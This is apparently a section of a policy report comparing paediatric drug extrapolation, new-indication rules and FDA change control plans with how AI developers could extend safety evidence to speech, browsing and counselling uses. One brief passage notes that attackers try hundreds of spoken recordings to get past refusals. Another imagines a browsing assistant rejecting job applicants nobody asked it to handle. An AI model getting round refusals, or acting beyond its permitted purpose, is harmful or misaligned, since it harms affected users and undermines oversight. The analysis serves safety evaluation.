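ICH adopted E11A, a more detailed guideline on children, in August 2024. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) took effect in January 2025, and FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) is the US version.

Regulators used to sort cases into full, partial or no extrapolation. E11A drops these categories and treats similarity as a continuum, which companies assess under three headings:

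1. **Disease.** The company compares causes, symptoms and the usual course of the illness. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, a stretched and weakened heart muscle, is similar in both. Adult evidence can therefore help with that group even though it doesn't carry over to heart failure in general.
2. **Pharmacology.** Children's organs are still maturing, so their bodies may absorb, break down and remove a drug differently.
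3. **Response to treatment.** If a drug acts only on a receptor that doesn't exist in the first six months of life, it won't work in young babies, whatever the dose.

The company reviews what it knows under these headings and writes an "extrapolation concept", which lists the similarities, differences, assumptions and gaps. An "extrapolation plan" then describes the studies that will fill those gaps. If the results contradict an assumption, the company revises the concept and may have to change the plan. Few AI developers would find this procedure strange, but it takes discipline to write down the gaps before choosing the tests.

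The size of the gaps determines the study's design. When there is strong evidence that the disease is similar in children and adults and that the same amount of drug will have a similar effect, as with many infections and partial-onset seizures, the company can use exposure matching. Exposure is how much of the drug reaches the body, usually measured in the blood. The company finds the dose that gives children roughly the adult exposure and relies on the adult trials for evidence that the drug works. If exposure isn't enough, it can also measure a biomarker, a biological sign that tracks the drug's effect. For larger gaps, the options progress from trials in which every child gets the drug, to trials that compare children with patients from outside the study, to randomised trials. Where the existing clinical evidence is very strong, the company may not need new data.

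Companies haven't always done the matching carefully. Mulugeta and Burckart (2016), in *Exposure Matching for Extrapolation of Efficacy*, found that only 7 of 86 paediatric trials had set in advance how close the exposures had to be. The ratio of children's exposure to adults' ranged from 0.36 to 3.60. E11A now asks companies to fix the target range and the acceptance criteria beforehand.

BioCentury's *Pediatric push* (2018) points out that extrapolating from adults to children also depends on evidence of similarity that companies don't routinely collect in adult studies. AI developers could make the same mistake by keeping only an overall refusal rate for typed requests. Without the individual requests and replies, they won't be able to compare typed exchanges with spoken ones later.

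### Why safety is harder to extend

For a long time regulators accepted adult evidence that a drug works in children but wanted new evidence that it is safe for them. E11A notes that extrapolation of safety "generally was considered unacceptable". Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Extrapolation to Support Pediatric Labeling* reports that FDA formerly would not accept extrapolated adult safety data in most cases.

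There was a good reason for the distinction. Researchers testing whether a drug works look for an effect they have already named, but a new population can suffer harms that nobody thought to look for or that the old population could never have shown. For example, corticosteroids can slow growth in children, which no trial in adults would reveal because adults have stopped growing.

E11A now allows companies to extrapolate safety too, again by degrees. The company considers how much safety evidence it has and how good it is, what the drug is known to do in the body, and whether children will take it for longer or at higher exposures. It also considers harms specific to an age group and differences that are easy to overlook, such as another medicine that children take alongside the drug or an inactive ingredient in the adult version. The guideline suggests considering extra safety data in particular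 when:

- the drug is a new molecule in a new class;
- it has known effects that raise concerns at certain ages;
- adult studies found a serious problem that would matter especially in children;
- the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is narrow.

Sometimes the efficacy studies provide all the evidence the company needs before approval. In other cases the company may have to follow children for years after approval, since a short trial can't show a slow effect on growth.

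Under E11A, companies should justify the size of a safety study clinically from the available data rather than set it arbitrarily. A round number such as 100 children could be far too small to detect a rare but serious harm, or larger than necessary if the only open question is the right dose. It would also let a company treat safety as settled once it had recruited enough children, even if it had studied the wrong thing.

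For well-understood classes of antibiotic, *Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* suggests supplementing the adult evidence with trials of only four to six children in each age group. But it warns that some drugs may pose greater risks to newborns than to older children, because newborns' immature blood–brain barrier may let more of the drug into the brain. Good results in six children wouldn't rule out an uncommon harm, so the argument that the drug is safe depends almost entirely on what doctors already know about its class.

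### How often extrapolation happens, and when it fails

Extrapolation is now normal in paediatric medicine. *Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* (2011) covers products that FDA considered between 1998 and 2008, and *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023) compares later periods. Their figures concern evidence that a drug works, not that it is safe.

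| Period | Full | Partial | None | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2008 | 14.5% | 68% | 17.5% | *Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* |
| 2009–2014 | 34% | 29% | 37% | *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* |
| 2015–2020 | 51% | 23% | 26% | *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* |
| 2015–July 2021 | 24% | 40% | 36% | Ye's team, reported by Schneider |

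The last two rows cover nearly the same years but give different rates of full extrapolation. They are based on different sets of products, 125 and 265, and may also use different criteria for separating full from partial extrapolation. This is a decent argument for abandoning the categories, as E11A did.

In the 1998–2008 group, 61 percent of products that used extrapolation gained a new paediatric use or age group, compared with 34 percent of those that didn't. This doesn't prove that extrapolation was accurate. Companies presumably used it where they already expected the drug to work, and it reduced the evidence they had to provide.

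Regulators gradually asked for less new evidence on drugs for juvenile arthritis. According to *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, the FDA decided after a 2019 workshop that studies of drug levels could meet its paediatric requirements for one common form, with adult arthritis trials supplying the evidence of benefit. For a related form, the FDA advised that companies might not even need a dedicated study of drug levels.

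In a presentation on extrapolation, Lynne Yao of FDA described four drugs that companies had tested in children with neurogenic bladder, in which nerve problems disturb bladder control. Only oxybutynin worked. For the other three, companies had based the doses on adults with overactive bladder, and the children had lower exposures than the adults. The trials may have failed because the doses were too low, but Yao also faulted the companies for not considering whether the two conditions were similar enough for exposure matching. Even careful matching does not help if the diseases respond differently. More broadly, *Development of Drug Therapies for Newborns and Children* (2017) reports that a high percentage of paediatric trials miss their main efficacy target.

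### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose something similar for machine-learning components in systems such as self-driving cars. When a developer retrains a component, even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so current practice requires a full new assessment and a new safety case. Picardi and colleagues want the work to be proportionate to the change.

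The developer starts with the assumptions in the original safety case and builds monitors to detect when one of them stops being true. If a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, the safety case holds only for adults, and the developer needs a monitor that detects other voices. Monitors can also use outside knowledge. If a car's camera detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the camera reading is probably wrong.

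When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, people who understand the safety case work out which parts of it the change affects. They may restrict how the system operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they try to limit the changes so that some of the old evidence still holds. The idea of limiting the changes comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze most of a neural network and train only some layers on new data. The developer then reassesses the affected parts of the safety case, updates the monitors and puts the system back into operation.

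No trial has tested this proposal. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model that learns in stages, or guidance on when a developer should collect more data and when it should restrict the system. They also note that detecting changes in complex inputs remains difficult.

A frozen part of a network can also behave differently, because its inputs can change. For example, a frozen language model with a new speech connector receives inputs that weren't in the typed tests.

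### E11A's questions for an AI system

E11A lists eight questions about extending safety evidence. Most have a reasonable counterpart for AI.

| Question about a drug for children | Question about an AI system | When the text assistant gains speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which ages will the study cover? | Which users, languages and conditions does the extension cover? | Accents, noisy rooms and perhaps children |
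| How much good safety evidence exists already? | How thorough were the old tests, and did they use this version of the model? | Plenty for typing, none for speech |
| Does the drug have known effects that matter for children? | Does the model have known weaknesses that the new setting could worsen? | Refusals that depend on wording |
| Could adult studies have missed harms specific to an age group? | Which harms could the old tests never have shown? | Misheard words, or distress audible only in the voice |
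| How do the length of treatment and size of effect compare? | How long will people use it, and how much will they rely on it? | Conversations may last longer |
| How do the expected drug levels compare? | Does the model receive the same information in both settings? | Nearly, with a transcript; unclear with an audio encoder |
| What do laboratory and animal studies show? | What do simulated users and studies of the model's internals show? | Tests with computer-generated voices |
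| What else differs, such as other medicines or ingredients? | What has changed around the model? | The text filter needs a transcript |

The comparison is weakest on drug levels, because AI developers have no equivalent measurement. If an antibiotic reaches the same concentration in a child's blood as in an adult's, doctors have good reason to expect it to kill the same bacteria. AI developers can check whether typed and spoken versions of a request produce similar activity inside the model, but they would still need to find out whether the model refuses both through the same mechanism.

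Some users also attack AI systems deliberately, whereas patients don't search for a dose that will hurt them. These users will try hundreds of recordings to get past a refusal and then share the one that works. E5 addresses inappropriate use, which is a start, but the average refusal rate from a small bridging study is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can find.

Bridging studies are easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can run paired tests on the same system, while a drug company cannot test the same person as an adult and a child at the same time. Paired tests also put no child at risk, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping bridging studies small. The developer could therefore run a much larger study of refusals than a drug company could run in children. Tests of the crisis claim would still need clinicians' time, and any study of real users in crisis would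 need the same care as a medical trial.

A critic could object that the method is circular, because the developer must judge how similar the settings are to decide how much to test, yet the tests are meant to establish that similarity. E11A's answer is to revise the concept as results come in. This helps with wrong assumptions but less with a harm nobody listed, so monitoring after launch is very important to this view.

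### What the developer would have to do

If the developer adds speech input by transcribing it and leaves the model and filter unchanged, the gaps are fairly small. The developer would run a paired test of harmful requests spoken with different accents and levels of noise, and ask clinicians to rate replies to spoken messages about suicide. Since the safety case assumes adult users, the developer would also need a monitor for children's voices.

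A model might refuse 99 percent of typed requests but only 97 percent of the same requests in speech. Under E5, a drug company can sometimes solve a problem like this by adjusting the dose. The developer might similarly find that the speech recogniser had garbled some of the requests, fix it, and repeat the test. If the rate stayed at 97 percent, the original claim wouldn't carry over, and the developer would have to add a safeguard or make a separate case that the lower rate was acceptable.

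A developer that trained an audio encoder together with the language model would need to run a larger study and repeat the typed tests.

For the browser, where little of the old evidence applies, the developer would need something close to a full trial, with hostile web pages and realistic tasks. E11A suggests a gradual approach. It recommends including adolescents in adult trials when they are similar enough to adults, and their results can then help extend the evidence to younger children. The developer could likewise let the assistant read pages first, then fill in forms that the user must approve, and only later press buttons by itself, using the results of each stage to plan the next.

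Moving the assistant to a student counselling service would require a study of its users. E5 would treat this change much like a difference in medical practice. The developer could first run a small pilot, with counsellors reading every conversation, to learn how often students in danger turn to the assistant and whether its replies get them to a person who can help.

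## The view that a new use needs its own evidence

Supporters of a stricter view want the developer to work out what could go wrong in the new use and support each safety claim with evidence from that use. This is more demanding than a bridging study, which starts from the old evidence and measures how far it applies to the new use. US drug law comes close to the stricter view when a company wants to sell an approved drug for another disease, and the EU's AI Act applies a version of it to AI systems whose purpose changes.

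### Safety as a property of a system in use

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so one number in the software grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The navigation units then shut down because of a fault that more Ariane 4 flights would never have revealed.

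The use also determines which risks are acceptable. Companies sold thalidomide from the late 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug is still just as dangerous to a fetus, but different people now take it, for different reasons and under close supervision.

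AI developers may have a particular reason to gather new evidence for a new use. As Feakins and colleagues point out, engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. An engineer who knows why a fan blade holds can estimate the load at which it will break, but a developer who knows only that the tests found no problem has evidence only about the problems those tests could find. In the running example, no typed test could have caught the assistant buying the wrong thing, because the assistant couldn't buy anything during those tests.

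Supporters of bridging studies would agree about the browser, but they disagree with the stricter camp about where to begin. A developer who begins by comparing the old setting with the new one will probably look for the old hazards in the new setting, and may never list the hazards that exist only there.

### How an approved drug gets a new indication

A company that wants to market an approved drug for a new condition files a supplement to its original application. It must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works for that condition. Congress defined this term in 1962 as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which FDA traditionally took to mean at least two trials. Since 1997 the law has explicitly let the agency accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. The company must also show that the benefits outweigh the risks for the new patients, who may be frailer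 or need the drug for longer.

Much of the old file still counts. The company can usually reuse its evidence on how it makes the drug, what the drug does in animals and how the body handles it. Side effects from the earlier trials count too, if the dose and the patients are similar. In guidance from 1998, FDA described when earlier clinical trials can also help to show that the drug works:

- A company may need no new trial of benefit for a different dose, schedule or form of the drug, if doctors understand how blood levels relate to the effect.
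- One new trial may be enough if there are good trials in a closely related disease, or in another stage of the same disease.
- One may also be enough for drugs such as antibiotics and cancer drugs, which have a similar purpose in many diseases. Success against one kind of tumour can support a single trial in another.

So the old trials can reduce the number of new ones, but a new disease normally requires at least one study of its own, which needn't be a randomised trial. In 2021 the FDA approved tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, for lung transplants. The main evidence was a study of records from a national transplant registry, and earlier trials in other organs served as confirmation. The records existed because doctors had already used the drug in lung patients for years.

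The drugs flecainide and encainide show why regulators insist on a separate study for a new use. Both suppress irregular heartbeats, and the FDA had approved them for patients with more serious rhythm disorders. Doctors reasoned that the drugs would also protect people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of this idea, limited to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

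A small bridging study that measured extra beats would have found that the drugs worked as well as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking only that the refusal rate carries over to a new use where refusals no longer prevent the main harm.

### What happens when a device gets a new intended use

A device with a new intended use can't be substantially equivalent to its predicate. US law then puts it in the highest-risk class by default, and the maker needs premarket approval. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead file a De Novo request, asking FDA to create a lower-risk category for the device. A maker whose device already has premarket approval must file a supplement for a new indication, usually with new clinical data.

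FDA used the De Novo route in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor having to interpret them. The company tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the setting where it would be used. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, other makers can use the device as a predicate, so in practice the stricter rule applies mainly to the first device of its kind.

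### Off-label prescribing

The FDA controls which drugs companies sell and what they say about them, but it doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine. Once a drug is on the market, a doctor may prescribe it for a condition on which the company has submitted no evidence. This is called off-label use, and the company generally may not promote it. In 2004 Pfizer agreed to pay $430 million because its subsidiary Warner-Lambert had marketed Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses.

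Off-label prescribing is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), estimated that 21 percent of the use of 160 common drugs was off-label, and that 73 percent of that use had little or no scientific support. Some off-label prescribing is excellent medicine, particularly for children and cancer patients, who often have no approved alternative.

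Eguale and colleagues later measured the harm in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), which followed about 46,000 primary care patients in Quebec. Off-label uses without strong evidence had about 1.5 times the rate of side effects of approved uses, while off-label uses with strong evidence had a rate close to that of approved uses. The study was observational, so sicker patients may explain part of the gap. But the results fit the stricter view rather well, since all the drugs had passed FDA-style reviews for some use, and the higher rate of side effects was concentrated in uses that lacked strong evidence of their own.

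Off-label prescribing is tolerable partly because a doctor examines the patient, knows what else the patient takes, and can be sued for a careless choice. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no doctor in that role.

### What an indication could mean for a general-purpose model

A drug's indication usually names a disease and a group of patients, but people use the same AI model for cover letters, homework, and questions about tax and rashes. No developer could write a safety case for every such use, so anyone who wants new evidence for each new use has to say what counts as one use.

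The maker's own description is one possible answer. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing contradicted it. The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't be binding even in final form.

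US rules on drugs and devices are more lenient toward makers. Since 2021 they have stated that a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe its product that way. The Commission's draft would give much more weight to what a provider can foresee. That seems sensible for a product sold on its ability to do almost anything, but it would also formally classify many ordinary chatbots as high-risk systems.

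A system's behaviour could also set the limits of its intended purpose. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* describes an example from the draft guidelines in which a general-purpose chatbot is not classed as a system for influencing elections, because it has sufficient safeguards against that use. But if refusals define the intended purpose, the boundary is only as reliable as the refusals. If an assistant declined typed requests for election propaganda but accepted spoken ones, it would have a new use that nobody had decided to offer.

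The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes another reading, in which the user who picks the specific use defines the purpose and may take on the provider's duties when that use is high-risk. This resembles off-label prescribing, except that the doctor does not take on the drug company's duties.

Drug regulators have also approved a few indications that cut across diseases. In 2017 FDA approved the cancer drug pembrolizumab for solid tumours in any organ if they had a particular DNA-repair defect. The evidence came from 149 patients with 15 types of cancer, about 40 percent of whom responded. The tumours shared a mechanism that explained why the drug should work. An AI developer might similarly define a use by the features that affect safety, such as "adults who type questions and receive answers, with no power to act". Cover letters and tax questions could then share one safety case, while speech,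 browsing and student counselling would each fall outside it. But biologists can test a tumour for the defect, and nobody has a comparable test for whether two uses of a language model fail in the same way.

### The AI Act's rules on changed systems and changed purposes

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, grading students and law enforcement. They also include systems that are themselves certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or that protect the safety of such products. Before a high-risk system is sold, the provider or an outside body must check that it meets the Act's requirements, in a process called a conformity assessment.

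Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through an example. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video of the candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification, since the purpose, the data and the kind of input have all changed. He finds smaller changes harder to classify:

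- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications.
- It lowers the score that an applicant needs to be shortlisted.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The last of these may happen without the retailer's involvement. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that other companies update, sometimes without notice, so the owner of an application can't freeze the version that passed its assessment.

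Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's obligations, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or repurposes a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. A company that builds a CV-filtering tool on top of a general-purpose chatbot would fall into the last group, even if it never changed the model.

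The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that fails to cooperate can be fined. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is more worrying when a company relies on a contract term than when it has real technical limits, because a customer who ignores the term takes on all the duties without getting the evidence.

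Article 3's definitions have applied since February 2025, but the start dates for Article 25 and the high-risk requirements have moved to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on sale before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A major extension to an older product could therefore make all the requirements apply to it. Companies also have few official standards to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

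### When a provider must update its report under the Code

The Code of Practice already applies to companies that have signed it, whatever people use their models for. Measure 7.6, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the kinds of change that can undermine a provider's earlier justification and so require the provider to update its report to the AI Office.

| What has changed | When the update is due |
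|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further, gives it more tools or lets it use more computing power per answer, and its abilities or behaviour change materially | Before release, if the provider made the change deliberately |
| People use the model in a materially different way, or companies build it into different systems | Within a reasonable time |
| A condition that the provider had named in advance as undermining its justification comes true | Within a reasonable time, unless a deliberate change to the model caused it |
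| The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or near miss | Within a reasonable time |
| New findings show that the old tests don't reflect real use, or much better tests become available | Within a reasonable time |

Before release, the provider has to finish a full assessment. It must identify the large-scale risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and reassess. The Code lets the provider reuse earlier work instead of starting from nothing. Providers can skip the routine six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer".

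The Code has two weaknesses from the strict point of view. First, no regulator has to approve the assessment before release, and a provider acting in good faith may send the AI Office an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. Second, the requirement to finish before release is tied to deliberate changes to the model, so a provider that starts selling an unchanged model to hospitals could apparently update its report after the new use has begun.

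### Would the rule block useful extensions?

Critics of the strict view point to drugs whose patents have expired. A new use for a cheap old drug may help many people, but no company expects to earn back the cost of the trial, so nobody applies for approval of that use. Similarly, AI developers might never pay for a separate safety case for people who speak a less common language or have a rare disability, which would leave those users with nothing or with an untested workaround.

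Supporters can reply that gathering evidence for a new use doesn't require repeating all the old work. Schnurr points out that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The FDA doesn't ask for new animal studies merely because a drug has a new indication. Since AI tests are cheaper than clinical trials, a developer also has less excuse than a drug company for not running them. These points answer much of the objection for refusals, but less of it for the crisis claim.

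A regulator could also restrict what companies claim while leaving people free to experiment, as the FDA does with off-label use. But this depends on someone competent deciding whether to try the new use, so it would work better for a system used in a hospital with its own safety team than for an app anyone can download.

Critics also object that almost every release is a new use. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. If that were enough to create a high-risk system, a great many employers would become providers. He warns that a low threshold would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk, and asks for guidance with worked examples. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including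 Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a higher threshold, though the problem he describes is real.

The usual reply is to require new evidence only when a change could create or increase a serious hazard. This is reasonable, but somebody then has to compare the old use with the new one to decide whether the change is that important. That concedes much to the other views, which start from the same comparison. The comparison is harder for general-purpose systems because, as Schnurr notes, they usually have no initial assessment of a defined purpose to compare with.

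Providers could also avoid new assessments by defining the original use very broadly. A strict reviewer would accept a broad definition only with equally broad evidence, so a provider that defined the use as "all conversation" would have to test the system on speech before launch.

Some changes of use are easy to miss. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses those scores to set alarms on the ward. The vendor improves the scoring system with newer data. The alarm system is unchanged, but it now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither product has a new purpose, and the scoring update may not count as a substantial modification. A safety case for the hospital's whole surgical pathway would be more likely to reveal the problem than separate cases for the two products.

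### The assistant under the strict view

When the assistant gains speech, the strict reviewer does not count the 99 percent refusal rate for typed requests as evidence about spoken ones. The developer has to test enough spoken requests to support the claim about refusals without the typed results, and have clinicians rate replies to people who speak about suicide. It can still reuse its training records and its tests of the filter on text. If the developer only transcribes speech and leaves the model unchanged, much of this work will probably confirm what it already knew. But testing refusals takes modest effort, and the developer might learn something about callers in crisis.

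European law is less demanding here. If the provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the text assistant isn't a high-risk system, so adding speech can't legally be a substantial modification. If the developer has signed the Code and its model is among the most advanced, the developer must consider whether speech materially changes what the model can do or how it behaves. New kinds of input aren't among the examples in Measure 7.6, but training an audio encoder together with the model would be further training, and any full assessment would then have to come before release.

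The strict view is most persuasive about the browser. The developer would list the hazards afresh and test each one with the assistant operating a browser. Under the Code, a browser is an additional tool, so if it materially changed what the model can do, the assessment would again be required before launch. Article 25 fits less well, because the assistant could end up serving a high-risk purpose that no company chose. For example, a user might ask it to fill a vacancy, and it might open a recruitment site and start rejecting applicants. Schnurr doubts that the Act's rule on changed purposes suits systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

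For the student counselling service, the strict reviewer would want evidence from students in counselling, even though the product is the same. The university might not become a provider under the AI Act, because counselling isn't on the Annex III list. That could change if it used the assistant to rank students by urgency, which might count as emergency triage of patients. The university would then need the developer's list of known failures and access for testing. The developer wouldn't have to supply either if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and the university would have to gather the evidence itself or leave the ranking to its counsellors.

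## The view that changes and tests should be agreed in advance

Supporters of advance agreement want the developer and the reviewer to settle the permitted changes, the tests and the pass marks before the developer builds a new feature. Developers often build the feature first and argue about the evidence later, when the feature already has a launch date and test results. Under an advance agreement, the developer could release a change without further review if it passed the tests. In December 2022 the US Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such agreements for medical devices. EU law and AI companies' own safety policies contain looser versions of the idea.

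### Why the pass mark should come first

Suppose an assistant refuses 97 percent of harmful spoken requests, and its developer considers 98 percent good enough. In a test of 500 spoken requests, the assistant needs 490 refusals to pass, and it has about an 11.5 percent chance of doing so by luck. If the developer writes five different sets of 500 requests and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 46 percent. The developer might sincerely decide that the first set had too many odd accents and replace it, or that 97 percent was good enough after all and lower the pass mark. It can't make either change if it has already agreed on the requests and the pass mark with someone else.

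Advance agreement also saves time. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median wait of 151 days for AI devices cleared through the 510(k) process in 2024. A developer that updated its product monthly would have about five newer versions by the time the FDA cleared the first. Some makers might leave a known weakness in place because the fix wasn't worth another submission.

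### What goes into an FDA change control plan

FDA calls the agreement a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits it with the device, and FDA authorises the two together. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise require a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device needs, and FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

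The plan begins by describing the changes. FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. The maker says how each change will affect performance, how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

Next comes a protocol. For each change, the maker explains:

- how it will collect data, who will decide the right answer for each case, and how it will keep the test data separate from the training data;
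- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will prompt it to do so;
- which measurements, statistical tests and pass marks it will use;
- how it will install the update, inform users and watch for problems afterwards.

The last part is an impact assessment, in which the maker compares the device with and without each change and sets out the benefits and risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another, because changes that are harmless on their own could cause problems together.

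The FDA wants the maker to test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. This helps prevent the slow decline that can happen when a reviewer compares each version only with the one before.

If a change misses its pass mark, the maker has to record the failure and hold the change back. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. A maker that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized. It also generally needs FDA's approval to revise the plan, so it can't simply lower the pass mark to let a failed change through.

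### A skin camera inside and outside the plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care providers with diagnosis. The maker has tested the software with one particular camera. The maker's plan allows it to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided the software performs well enough on them.

The maker tests the software with two phones and finds that it performs as well as it did with the original camera. It updates the label, tells users, and releases the change without a new submission. Later it wants to use images from a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention, and to sell patients a version that advises them whether to see a dermatologist. Both changes need a new submission, and FDA notes that the patient version brings many risks that the plan doesn't address.

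FDA would probably not have accepted the thermal camera in the maker's original plan, although it decides case by case. It accepts new sources of the same kind of signal, such as another model of camera. For new types of input it accepts only "limited modifications", such as adding the patient's age, and a heat image is probably too large a step.

The patient version would be even harder to include. Every change in a plan must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, its approved indications. FDA thinks most changes to either would be difficult to judge in advance, but it may make exceptions for small ones, such as naming an additional device that works with the software.

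The maker has to keep to the agreed method as well as the agreed change. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software for a group of patients, as its plan allows, but has to establish the right answers in a different way from the one agreed. Because the method has changed, the maker needs to make a new submission.

### A plan in use

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. Under its plan, the maker added age, sex and the result of a breathing test, and kept the old version for patients who lacked the breathing result.

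The maker ran both versions on the same 300 patients from the original trial. It had agreed beforehand that the results must rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either of two measures. The new version detected 44.6 percent of patients who had the disease, compared with 41.0 percent for the old one. It correctly classified 88.0 percent of patients without it, compared with 86.6 percent. Those gains could be due to chance, but the new version clearly met the agreed standard.

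It is encouraging that this plan covered new types of input, but they were three simple facts about the patient. The allowance of 10 points was also generous for software that originally found only 41 percent of cases. Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison precise, but a maker that tests version after version on them may gradually fit its software to those patients. Employees of the maker took part in the study, so an independent test on new patients would be more convincing.

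### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent). Almarie and colleagues counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone (16.7 percent).

These counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 devices with plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 22 in radiology in 2025 alone. That review also found that FDA's public database and individual device summaries disagreed for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans, which may explain part of the difference.

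The law firm Ropes & Gray questioned whether preparing a plan would speed up updates enough to justify the work. The public also learns rather little about existing plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) says that all four elements the researchers looked for were publicly reported for 72 percent of the plans in the Dabek study. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified what decline in performance would prompt retraining. FDA may have seen these details privately, but doctors who rely on the devices can't check them.

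The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices as of June 2026, apparently none of them generative. So FDA's experience with plans seems to come entirely from software that does much narrower tasks than a chatbot.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification, and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the provider determined it at the first conformity assessment and documented it. This follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which doesn't yet include the amendments of July 2026.

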